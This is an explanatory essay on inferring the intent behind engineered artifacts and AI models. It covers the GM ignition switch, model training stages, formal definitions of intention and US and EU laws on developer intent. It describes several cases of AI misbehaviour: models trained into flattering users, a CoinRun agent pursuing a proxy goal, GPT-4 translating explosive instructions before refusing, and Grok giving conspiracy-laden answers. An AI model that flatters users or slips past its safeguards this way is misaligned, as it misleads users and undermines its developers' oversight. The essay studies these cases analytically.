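# Measuring design intent in engineered artifacts and inferring what AI developers intended

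## What is design intent, and what is there to inspect in an AI model?

Design intent is what the makers of an artifact meant it to do, including the effects they chose as means to an end. It differs from the specification, the written statement of what the artifact should do, and from the artifact's actual behaviour. Engineers need to recover design intent when they repair or alter something whose makers have left. Accident investigators and courts need it to decide whether a harmful feature was a choice or a mistake. Regulators may likewise want to know whether somebody at an AI company wanted its chatbot to flatter users or steer them towards one supplier, and the legal consequences can depend on the answer. Intent is harder to establish for an AI model than for a machine part, because the model's behaviour comes out of training and nobody writes it down in advance.

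### A switch that turned too easily

The ignition switch that General Motors (GM) fitted to the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars is a well-documented case in which purpose, specification and behaviour did not match. GM began designing it in 1997. According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014), the company wanted a switch that was cheaper and more reliable than its existing ones and could be used across its vehicle range. GM also cared how the key felt, and customers had complained of stiff, "cheap-feeling" switches, as the Toledo Blade reported in *GM redesigned ignition switch to give small cars European feel* (2014). Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in June 2014 that the company had wanted something like the feel of a European sports car.

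The specification for the ignition switch called for a torque, or twisting force, of 20 newton-centimetres (N-cm) to turn the key from "run" to "accessory". In March 2001 Raymond DeGiorgio, the GM engineer in charge of the switch, set a tolerance of plus or minus 5 N-cm. In February 2002 an engineer at the supplier, Delphi, reported torque as low as 9.5 N-cm. The Delphi engineer warned that a fix might crack the rotors, wear out the catch that holds the key in place and harm the electrical functions. DeGiorgio replied that he would not compromise the switch's electrical performance. Electronic Design reports that the switch went into production unchanged, with his knowledge and approval.

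A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock the key out of "run". The engine would then stall, the power steering would fail and the airbags would not deploy. By September 2015 GM had acknowledged 15 deaths, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*).

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone at GM wanted the cars to stall. Stalling was a side effect, meaning an effect that a design's makers did not aim at, whether or not they foresaw it. GM's engineers knew about the stalls for some years but did not consider them a safety matter, as Valukas testified in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), so they argued about whether a fix was worth the money. At an earlier hearing, published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee as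 *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2015), Representative Diana DeGette put the extra cost that GM had found unacceptable at 57 cents. Foreseeing a side effect does not by itself make it an aim, though some formal tests of intention draw the line elsewhere.

A missed specification does not necessarily mean that a design has departed from its purpose, as the later history of GM's ignition switches suggests. In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a version with a stronger spring and plunger. Delphi told congressional investigators that most of these redesigned switches still had torque readings of 15 N-cm or less, at or below the bottom of the permitted range, according to Gardner Business Media's *Redesigned GM Ignition Switch Didn't Meet Specs*. Yet reports of airbags failing to deploy fell dramatically after the change, as Representative Marsha Blackburn pointed out at the June hearing. Conversely,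 the Chevrolet Camaro's ignition met every GM engineering specification, but a knee could still knock the key out of "run", and GM recalled 511,528 of the cars, according to the company's own announcement in Automotive World's *GM proactively announces four new recalls* (2014). The original Cobalt switch had 60 specifications, and a committee aide quoted in Just Auto's *US Congress to eye GM ignition switch approval process* said it was unclear what missing one of them meant.

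### Ideal, design and revealed specification

AI safety researchers have their own names for these distinctions, which come from a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini. It was the first on DeepMind's safety research blog, which Vika announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018). As Analytics India Magazine summarised it, the ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the blueprint the builders actually use, and the revealed specification is the resulting behaviour. The idea was familiar to safety engineers. In *AI and safety* (2018), a message to a safety engineering mailing list, Rob Alexander of the University of York pointed out that products without software can show the same mismatch between specifications. He thought machine learning had only added more ways to produce it.

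In engineering, a design specification is a document. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses the term more broadly, for whatever the designer implements: the environment in which a system learns, the function that calculates its rewards, and the algorithm that trains it. A developer can publish a careful description of how its model should behave and then train the model on rewards that match the description poorly. Someone investigating an AI model therefore has to distinguish what the developer wanted, what it wrote down, what training rewarded, and what the model does.

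For the ignition switch, the counterpart to the extra item is the parts that GM agreed to accept. Delphi's chief executive told Congress that "Our product met the requirements of the customer" (WGBH, *CEO of Ignition Switch Maker Says No Responsibility for GM Deaths*, 2014). That is true only if GM's approval counts as the requirement, rather than its written torque figure.

Current research agendas preserve the separation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates the problem of capturing the "desired intent" in a specification from the problems of building a system that meets the specification and verifying that it does. A system can pass verification even if its specification fails to capture the intent, as the Camaro would have.

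### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its weights, which are billions of numbers or more, determine those probabilities. The weights start out random. A training program then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect a quantity called the training objective, adjusts all the weights slightly to improve that objective, and repeats this many times. The developer chooses the training text and the objective, and both change between stages of training.

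In pretraining, a model is trained to predict the next token in passages from an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The training program lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A pretrained model will continue almost any text plausibly, but it will follow a question with more questions as readily as with an answer. Developers therefore fine-tune it on conversations that show how an assistant should respond, which people have written or selected, or other models have generated. The objective is still prediction, but on a far smaller and more deliberately chosen set of texts.

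People find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, which is the reason for the next stage. Raters, human or machine, compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. From this preference data the developer trains a reward model, which gives each response a score r. The usual assumption is that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

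so that equal scores mean an even chance, and a wider gap means a more predictable choice. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the raters' decisions.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the program makes high-scoring responses more probable. To stop the model from drifting into gibberish that happens to score well, developers commonly subtract a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the version that entered this stage. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer often replaces the reward model. Some developers train directly on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, and many repeat or interleave the stages.

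The system prompt comes last and does not change the model's weights. It is ordinary text that gives the model standing instructions before the user's message, and whoever runs the service can rewrite it at any time.

| Stage | Choices that leave a trace in the finished model | Choices that leave none |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Size, architecture and vocabulary; the broad mix of languages, subjects and dates in the data | Sources considered and dropped; the reasons for each filter |
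| Fine-tuning on examples | House style, stock phrases, typical refusals | Instructions to the writers; examples thrown out in review |
| Preference data and reward model | The raters' average leanings | Rating guidelines; disagreements among raters; the reward model itself, unless the developer keeps and shares it |
| Reinforcement learning | Habits that earned reward, shortcuts included | The reward formula; abandoned runs; the reason for releasing this version and not another |
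| System prompt | None in the weights; the wording may surface in the model's answers | Earlier wordings; the purpose of each instruction |

Even when a developer's choice leaves a trace in a model, something else could usually have left the same trace. Suppose an auditor questions a model and finds that it contains almost no information about a certain pesticide. The developer may have filtered the subject out of the training data as dangerous, or the collected web pages may have contained little about it, and the model will look much the same in either case.

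### Behaviour that nobody wrote

If a conventional program favours one supplier, that is because a programmer wrote an instruction to do so, and the version history often shows who wrote it and when. Language models have code too, but it runs the training and the arithmetic, and it could be identical for a blunt model and a flattering one. Those models would differ in their weights, and no one wrote any of the weights to produce a given behaviour. Training set them all together, in response to data that no one has read in full.

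A model can therefore develop a strong habit that nobody chose. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers, one plain and one flattering, and pick the flattering one 55 times in 100. By the formula above, a reward model that fits these choices will score flattery higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The policy that best satisfies the penalised objective multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their scores. With β at 0.05, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of flattery by e^4, or about 55, so a model that started out giving the two answers equally often would end up flattering about 98 times in 100. Real training usually stops well short of that optimum, and developers watch for such drift. Still, a preference too slight for any one rater to notice can become a near-constant habit, and a manager who had told the raters to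 reward flattery might have got much the same model.

The reward is also only one possible source of failure. A model may fail to learn what a sound objective rewarded, or may learn it and then behave unreliably in conditions that training did not cover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that an investigator has to trace an observed failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these, rather than blame the objective by default. Its argument also implies that a difference between the stated goal and the human one does not establish a defect that matters, because any stated goal leaves something out.

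### From the model to the objective, and from the objective to the makers

Inferring a developer's intention from a finished model takes two steps. The first is to use the model's weights and behaviour to infer its training objective, meaning what training rewarded. The second is to use that objective to infer what the developer wanted.

Either can fail while the other holds. The flattering model might have come from a reward for flattery, from a reward for high user ratings, or from the slightly biased raters in the example, and the auditor may not be able to tell which from its answers alone. Even if the auditor establishes that training rewarded high user ratings, the developer may have wanted useful answers and used ratings as the closest available measure, or it may have wanted people to keep coming back. *Alignment of Language Agents* defines misspecification as a mistake in implementing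 the task, and an auditor who assumes that a misspecified objective matches the developer's aim will get the aim wrong.

GM's investigators faced the same two steps with a much simpler object. McSwain Engineering (2014) measured a torque of 9.24 N-cm on a switch from the 2005 model year and 17.57 N-cm on a new replacement part. Comparisons like this exposed a redesign that DeGiorgio had approved without changing the part number, which had confused GM's own engineers for years. But a torque reading can't show whether an engineer wanted a loose key or accepted one to protect the electrical contacts. To find that out, Valukas needed DeGiorgio's emails and interviews with the people involved, and neither GM nor Delphi could produce the file from the switch's original production approval in 2002.

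He had a single engineer to ask, but many teams usually make the choices about a language model, and they may have wanted different things from the same training run. The model may also behave as though it had a goal of its own. That behavior is another fact about the artifact, and it is evidence of the developer's intention only through the same two inferences.

How much an auditor must infer depends on the access level, meaning what the developer lets the auditor inspect. An auditor who sees only outputs, or outputs and weights, must infer the objective from the artifact and then the intention from the objective. Training records can make the first step unnecessary, because the reward code and settings specify what training rewarded. The second step still requires internal documents and people who remember why they chose that reward over the alternatives.

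## When does an effect count as intended and not merely caused?

To establish what a developer intended, even a reader with a complete set of internal documents needs a rule for telling effects that people wanted from effects they only caused. Philosophers have asked both what an object is for and what a person was trying to bring about by acting in a certain way, and these questions are easy to confuse. Design intent concerns the second question, but investigators usually start from the object, so answers to the first matter too.

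### What an artifact is for

The most familiar view is that an artifact is for whatever its maker meant it to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artifact*, Karen Neander thinks it is enough for a designer to believe or hope that a thing will have some effect and to select it for that purpose. The thing then has its function immediately, even if it has never been used. But someone who hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe also selects the heel for an effect, so this view makes it hard to distinguish what a shoe is for from what somebody happens to do with it.

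Ruth Millikan instead defines function by history. A thing's proper function is, roughly, what its ancestors did that helps explain why it exists. People kept making flat-irons because earlier ones pressed clothes. A device with no ancestors, Millikan says, derives its function from the purpose its maker had in mind. Beth Preston keeps the historical account but drops these derived functions. She adds "system functions", the roles things play in a present arrangement, such as that of a dinner plate under a potted plant.

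In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) characterise artifacts by their use plans and argue that function is the wrong starting point. A use plan is a plan for using an object to reach some goal. The designer must have grounds for expecting the plan to work, given the object's physical properties, and must pass the plan on to users.

Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, gives the maker the least authority. He works out what a thing is for by considering what it would be good at, an approach known as the design stance. He argues that the Antikythera mechanism, a set of ancient Greek bronze gears found in a shipwreck, was almost certainly a model of the planets, because its gears would have made it a good one. He calls the inventor of a device "just another user", who usually knows more about it than others do but can be wrong.

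The accounts diverge over objects that people have repurposed and objects that do not work.

| Account | A flat-iron that now props open a door | The first alarm clock ever made, which never worked |
|---|---|---|
| Intention (Neander) | Pressing clothes for its maker, propping doors for its present owner | Waking people, which it fails to do |
| History plus derived functions (Millikan) | Pressing clothes | Waking people, because its maker meant it to |
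| History alone (Preston) | Pressing clothes is its proper function, propping doors a system function | No proper function |
| Use plan (Houkes and Vermaas) | Pressing clothes on the designer's plan, propping doors on the owner's | Waking people, if the designer had good reason to expect success |
| Design stance (Dennett) | Propping doors, since better irons now exist | Whatever it is good for, perhaps holding down paper |

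Dennett accepts that a maker's purpose may be an "incontrovertible historical fact", but denies that it settles what the thing is for now. Somebody investigating design intent wants the historical fact, and can treat a judgement about function as evidence for it. The psychologist Paul Bloom describes roughly this inference. He argues that people infer what a maker had in mind from the object's shape and use, so they would not class flat-irons as doorstops even if every flat-iron in existence were holding a door open.

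Under the historical account, an AI model could have a function that nobody intended. Suppose a company tests several versions of a chatbot and always builds the next one from the version that kept the most users. If flattering versions repeatedly keep the most users, flattery persists because it retains people, which is close to what Millikan means by a proper function. Yet nobody at the company might know that the chatbot flatters. An auditor who established this function would have explained why the chatbot flatters without showing that anyone meant it to.

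### The intention with which somebody acts

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the counterfactual idea that a person intends an effect if she would not have acted had her action made no difference to it.

One of their examples shows why the simple rule needs revising. Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch. He values each death at 50 and staying out of jail at 200. As long as he thinks the chance of jail is below one in four, he would plant the bomb even if one of them were going to die anyway, because it would still kill the other. The rule therefore implies that he intended neither death.

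The repaired definition takes effects in sets. Choose some of the effects of the action and suppose that they would have happened anyway. If an alternative action then becomes at least as good by the person's own lights, and no smaller selection of effects would make it so, the person acted in order to influence everything in the selection. In symbols, the condition is

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with the effects in S held as a would have left them),

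where EU is expected utility, a is the action taken, a′ is an alternative and S is the smallest selection that works. If both deaths were certain, Louis would have no reason to bring the bomb, and one certain death would not be enough to stop him, so he intended to influence both.

A person can mean to affect an outcome without intending the result that follows. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung means to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the intended outcome is the one the person values most among those he thinks possible.

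Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in that addition. They imagine a recommendation algorithm that benefits when users keep watching, and benefits most when a user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot bring about. Under the 2018 definition the algorithm intends people to watch only when they are asleep. Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that some other action would also cause it would make the other action just as good. Their full version has three conditions:

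- The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes, each tied to the circumstances in which the agent's action brings it about.
- If those outcomes were certain in those circumstances, some alternative would be at least as good for the agent.
- No smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would have the same result.

The sleeping users drop out because they would have gone on watching whatever the algorithm did.

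In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would not have started the fire if the money were coming anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, since he would have started the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Steps towards a goal count as intended too. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

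### A training change that keeps users

Suppose a developer is considering a training change that costs 3 units and raises user retention by an amount worth 5. The change has a net value of 2, and leaving the model alone is worth 0, so the developer makes the change. Some of the gain comes from the model flattering people more.

If flattery accounts for 4 of the 5, the change without it would be worth 1 − 3 = −2, and the company would not have made it. Flattery was therefore a means, and the company intended it even if nobody there liked it. If flattery accounts for only 1, the change without it would be worth 4 − 3 = 1, and the company would still have made it, so flattery was a side effect. Ward and colleagues' test, which asks what the company would do if the value from flattery were coming anyway, gives the same answers. With 4 guaranteed, leaving the model alone would be worth 4 and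 changing it only 2, so the company would leave it alone. With 1 guaranteed, the company would still make the change. Under both tests, flattery is intended if it accounts for more than 2, the net value of the change.

These figures must be the developer's estimates at the time of the decision. If the team expected the gain to come from faster answers, but it came from flattery, the team did not intend the flattery. A team that counted on flattery for a gain of 4 did intend it, even if the flattery produced no gain.

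The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides up the effects. When flattery brings 1 and the other 4 come from a single source, such as faster answers, flattery counts as a side effect. If the analyst splits that 4 into four separate improvements worth 1 each, the formal definitions classify flattery as intended, although nobody at the company wants anything different. With any one of the five effects guaranteed, making the change would still be better than leaving the model alone, by 2 to 1. With any two guaranteed, the options would be equally good, so any pair that includes flattery is a smallest sufficient set. An analyst can avoid this only by using the divisions that the developers used when they decided.

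Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that intention depends on the choice of model. In a variant of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track where a man's body will stop it. If the model lists hitting the man and his death separately, the person who diverts the trolley intends only to hit him. If it lists them as one event, the person also intends his death. A developer who admits to wanting warm, agreeable answers but denies wanting flattery relies on a similar separation.

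Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both effects if the alternative is not working, but only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is a job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents. By the same reasoning, if every option open to a developer would have raised retention equally, retention cannot explain why the developer chose the one that flatters users.

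### Would the process have adapted?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use a related test to decide whether something is pursuing a goal at all. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

In one example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares. It reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1 and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it will adapt by going left. A further experiment separates the goal from the means. If the mouse's position made no difference to whether it got cheese, it would stop adjusting to how slippery the ice was, so its position mattered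 to it only as a way of getting cheese.

If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it. They take the same view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which no longer adapt once training has ended.

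A language model is created by both a training program and a group of people. The program would have produced less flattery if flattery had earned less reward, which is a fact about the training objective. Whether the people would have changed the reward if they had learned that flattery didn't keep users on the service is a fact about their intention. Nobody can rerun the company's decision to find out, although engineers can repeat a training run at some expense. An auditor can instead look for times when people learned that an effect was larger or smaller than they had thought, and see what they did next.

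Kenton and colleagues' proofs assume that agents know about each change, always choose the best option and never switch between equally good ones without a reason. Companies don't always behave this way. For example, a team may keep a reward that encourages flattery long after it has stopped benefiting the company, because nobody has got round to removing it.

Ward and colleagues also have a version of their test that doesn't require knowing the agent's goals. The tester makes an outcome certain and sees whether the agent's behaviour changes. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. One agent had learned the game with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. Anyone who inferred the developers'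 goal from the agent's behaviour would have been wrong.

The test can mislead if the intervention changes more than the outcome. OpenAI's GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the result implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized that the instructions were for C-4 until the user named it, though they don't rule out that the teaching was intentional. Evidence about companies has the same weakness. If a developer drops a reward that encourages flattery after newspapers write about it, the publicity may have made flattery bad for business, or managers may have learned about the flattery from the articles.

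### Aim, foresight, recklessness, negligence and ignorance

In the version of the retention change where flattery brings only 1, the developer does not need the flattery but may still have known about it. If the team expected more flattery and went ahead, it foresaw the increase without aiming at it, as Bob did with Alice's car. If the team thought flattery might well increase and took the risk without good reason, it was reckless. If the possibility never occurred to the team but should have, it was negligent. If no reasonable check would have revealed the problem, the team was simply ignorant.

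Some definitions of intention include foreseen effects. Ward and colleagues distinguish the direct intent that they formalise from indirect intent, which covers almost certain side effects. For example, a person who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on the plane indirectly intends to kill the people on board. The law may treat these deaths much like deaths the bomber aimed to cause, but they are still a side effect under the counterfactual definitions.

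In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, blame does not require intention. They measure blame by how much more likely the action made the outcome than an alternative would have, and reduce it if the alternative was more burdensome. The probabilities need not be the person's own. If a lazy doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings, his blame is calculated from the probabilities he would have had if he had read them.

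Suppose a team sees no risk that its change will make a model flatter people, but a routine test would have shown a 60 per cent chance of flattery with the change and a 10 per cent chance without it. The team's degree of blame is zero when calculated from its own beliefs, but 0.5 when calculated from the beliefs it should have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner account for cost by multiplying the degree of blame by (N − extra cost)/N, where N is chosen to fit the situation and must be larger than the cost of any option. If the safer option costs 2 more and N is 10, the degree of blame falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A higher degree of blame does not make the flattery any more intended. Likewise, whether GM's engineers should have recognised the stalling as a safety problem is a question about negligence, not about what they wanted.

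### Whose intention counts when hundreds of people build a system?

On the standard philosophical view, intention is a feature of individual minds. Groups do not appear to have minds or brains, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* points out, so it is unclear how a company could intend anything.

One answer is that a group can be an agent in its own right. The philosopher John Searle rejects this because it would create a new mind whenever people acted together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Shared Agency* raises a different difficulty, which is that a group's aim, if it has one, may not be shared by the people doing the work. During the space race, a graduate student with an American research grant might have worked on rockets without caring whether the United States beat the Soviet Union. Similarly, an engineer who tunes a reward function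 may not care why the company wants it.

Other philosophers build group intention out of individual ones. For Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, each member must intend to do her part, believe that the conditions for success hold, and believe that the members mutually believe this. Searle objects that business graduates who each pursue their own selfish interests, believing that selfishness benefits humanity, could meet these conditions without acting together. He thinks an intention of the form "we will do this" is a basic attitude, which a person can have even while hallucinating the other members. That leaves him little to say about how the members' intentions must fit together.

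On Michael Bratman's account of shared intention, each member of a group intends that they act together and that their detailed plans fit together. If two people both intend to paint a house, but one intends to paint it all green and the other all purple, they do not share an intention to paint it. Members can have different reasons, though, as rival politicians do when they pass a law together. Margaret Gilbert requires an open commitment that nobody can leave without the others' agreement, a requirement that critics find too strong.

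Bratman's account fits how companies work, and it limits what an auditor can conclude. Suppose one manager approves the retention change to speed up answers, another because it makes the model flatter people, and a third to meet a deadline. They may share an intention to release the change, but they do not share an intention to make the model flatter people.

An auditor can also apply the counterfactual test to the decision procedure, without assuming that the committee has a mind of its own. Suppose three managers vote on the change. One believes that flattery brings 4 of the 5, and the other two believe that it brings 1. If flattery had brought nothing, the first manager would have voted no and the other two would have voted yes. Under majority rule the change would still have passed, so flattery was a means for the first manager but a side effect of the committee's decision. If the vote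 had to be unanimous, the change would have failed without the flattery, so flattery was a means for the committee too.

Sometimes a group produces an effect that no member intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. One fisherman's restraint would make little difference, so each has a low degree of blame, but the fleet as a whole has a degree of blame close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide that blame among the fishermen. Engineers who each add a few slightly flattering examples to the training data would be in much the same position.

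A procedure can also appear to have an aim that nobody involved had. The company that always builds on the chatbot version with the best retention would have chosen other versions if flattery had driven users away. By the test of adaptation, its procedure was selecting for flattery. The managers who set it up intended retention. Whether they also intended flattery as a means depends on what they expected the procedure to select, which can't be inferred from a rule to keep whichever version retains the most users.

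## What must be shown about an AI developer's intent in law?

Some laws that apply to AI developers require a regulator to prove what the developer wanted. Others depend on what the developer said its product was for, or on whether its claims misled customers. An internal email that decides a case under one law can therefore be irrelevant under another.

### Texas makes intent the test

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026 as chapter 552 of the state's *Business and Commerce Code*. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a group that civil rights law protects. A disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one such group, does not prove that intent by itself.

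The act does not define intent, so courts will probably borrow from older discrimination law. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans, although legislators knew it would mostly benefit men. The court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a course of action at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, and not merely "in spite of" it. This is close to the distinction philosophers draw between a means and a foreseen side effect.

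As a rule of evidence, the disparate-impact clause is reasonable. Suppose that 2 per cent of companies making hiring software want to exclude older applicants, and that 95 per cent of their systems show a gap between age groups, while 60 per cent of the other companies' systems show one because the software learned from past hiring decisions. Finding a gap then raises the probability that a company wanted to exclude older applicants from 2 per cent to only about 3 per cent. The gap can still count alongside other evidence. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corporation* (1977), the Supreme Court listed the events leading up to a decision, departures from normal procedure and what the decision-makers said at the time as possible evidence of intent. If a developer skipped its usual bias test for a single product, that would be evidence of this kind.

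Other prohibitions in the Texas act use different wording. A developer may not build a system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. For violations of constitutional rights, and for producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes, the state must show that the harm was the developer's "sole intent". Read literally, "sole intent" would excuse almost any business. A company that sells an app for making unlawful deepfakes, for example, also intends to earn money from them. A court could avoid this result by considering only what the company built the app to do, and not why it wanted to sell it.

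Only the state attorney general can bring a case under the act, and a consumer's complaint through the office's website is enough to start an investigation. The attorney general may then demand:

- a general account of the system's purpose, intended use, setting and benefits
- the type of data used to program or train it
- the categories of data it takes in
- the kinds of output it produces
- the metrics used to judge its performance
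- its known limitations
- the monitoring and user safeguards in place after release
- any other relevant documents reasonably necessary to the investigation

Only the first item deals directly with purpose, and the company writes the answer after learning that it is under investigation. The metrics may be more revealing, because the company chose them while it was building the system. The attorney general would have to rely on the last item, which is broad, to get the training objective or the reasons for rejecting an alternative. In *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, Ferraro and Saber (2025) imagine a single Texan making an unsworn complaint that a language model censors users. The attorney general could then demand documents from both the company offering the model and the out-of-state company that built it.

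Penalising anyone is much harder. The attorney general must give 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. A company also has a defence if it discovered the violation through its own testing. This defence is odd in a law about intent, because people usually know what they intend without testing a product. It makes more sense if one team had an aim that the rest of the company did not know about.

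### What federal agencies can ask of vendors

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, covers the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan, and forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A model that leans to one side by accident might therefore fail the neutrality requirement without breaking the ban on intentional encoding. The exception makes the ban mainly about hidden aims, so a partisan system prompt that users can read seems not to violate it.

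*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which Vought directs, issued the document as memorandum M-26-04. Agencies must request a minimum set of materials from vendors and may ask for more if their planned use calls for it.

| Level | What the agency requests |
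|---|---|
| Minimum | Acceptable use policy; model, system or data cards, which are developers' summaries of such things as training, risks and test scores; user guides; a way for users to report violations |
| Enhanced: training | Steps that affect factual accuracy; system prompts; types of output that filters block; red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs; training outside the United States; changes made to satisfy foreign regulators |
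| Enhanced: evaluation | Results and methods of bias tests; scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy |
| Enhanced: customer controls | Adjustable instructions and filters; tools for comparing outputs; features that show where an answer came from |
| Enhanced: changes by other vendors | Prompts, filters, fine-tuning or other controls that a reseller has added |

System prompts are the most direct evidence of intention in either list, because somebody wrote each instruction. Neither list expressly includes preference data or reward models, although a political lean could easily enter a model through them. An agency might argue that instructions to raters belong among the training steps that affect accuracy, but the memorandum does not require it to request them. Vought also advises agencies, where practicable, to avoid compelling vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as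 weights. For an inquiry into intent, the lack of preference data probably matters more than the lack of weights, since a lean in the weights would look much the same whether or not anybody intended it.

*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for not requiring them to name their data sources. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the large developers already had contracts. Hickok's organisation and others had warned OMB that xAI's model Grok violated the order, citing answers that contained conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points. As of March 2026 the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use. Those answers are evidence that Grok is not neutral, but showing that xAI intentionally encoded the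 views would require access to its prompts, training records or staff.

Vought tells agencies to make the disclosure requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. As in Texas, developers can avoid the main sanction by fixing the model, whatever they originally intended. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

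### Purpose as the provider states it

The European Union's AI Act avoids much of this difficulty by defining a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. If a company offers a tool for screening job applicants, the rules for that use apply, and a regulator does not have to find out whether the managers privately intended something else. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider foreseeable misuse, so describing a product narrowly does less to reduce their obligations.

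The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, to keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. *Annex XI* lists what the documentation must contain, including the tasks the model is meant to perform, how the developer obtained and filtered the data, the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", and what the model is "designed to optimise for". For the most capable models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk, the documentation must also cover alignment and fine-tuning where applicable.

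Annex XI therefore comes closer than either American list to requiring both the training objective and the design rationale (the recorded reasons for a decision). A serious answer about what a model optimises for would have to describe its reward signals. But the annex allows developers to fit the level of detail to a model's size and risk, and a developer could write that its model optimises for helpfulness. That statement might describe the company's hopes, its instructions to raters or the score that training increased, and only the score is the training objective.

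The act's documentation duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin that month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them, some until August 2028.

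The act's ban on manipulative AI, in force since February 2025, applies to techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A regulator that can prove the effect does not have to prove that the developer intended it. But the technique must be subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative", so purpose can still matter.

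### Objective intent in medical devices

In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. A company could avoid regulation by denying that intention if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to accept its word. Under the federal rule 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA instead considers the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labelling. It can infer this intent from what they or their representatives have said, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which they distribute it.

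Suppose a company sells a "wellness companion" with a notice that it does not diagnose, but has fine-tuned the model on thousands of conversations in which doctors diagnose depression. Those conversations are part of the product's design, and the FDA could plausibly cite them as evidence of the company's real intention. Under the EU definition, the relevant evidence would mainly be what the company had written about those conversations.

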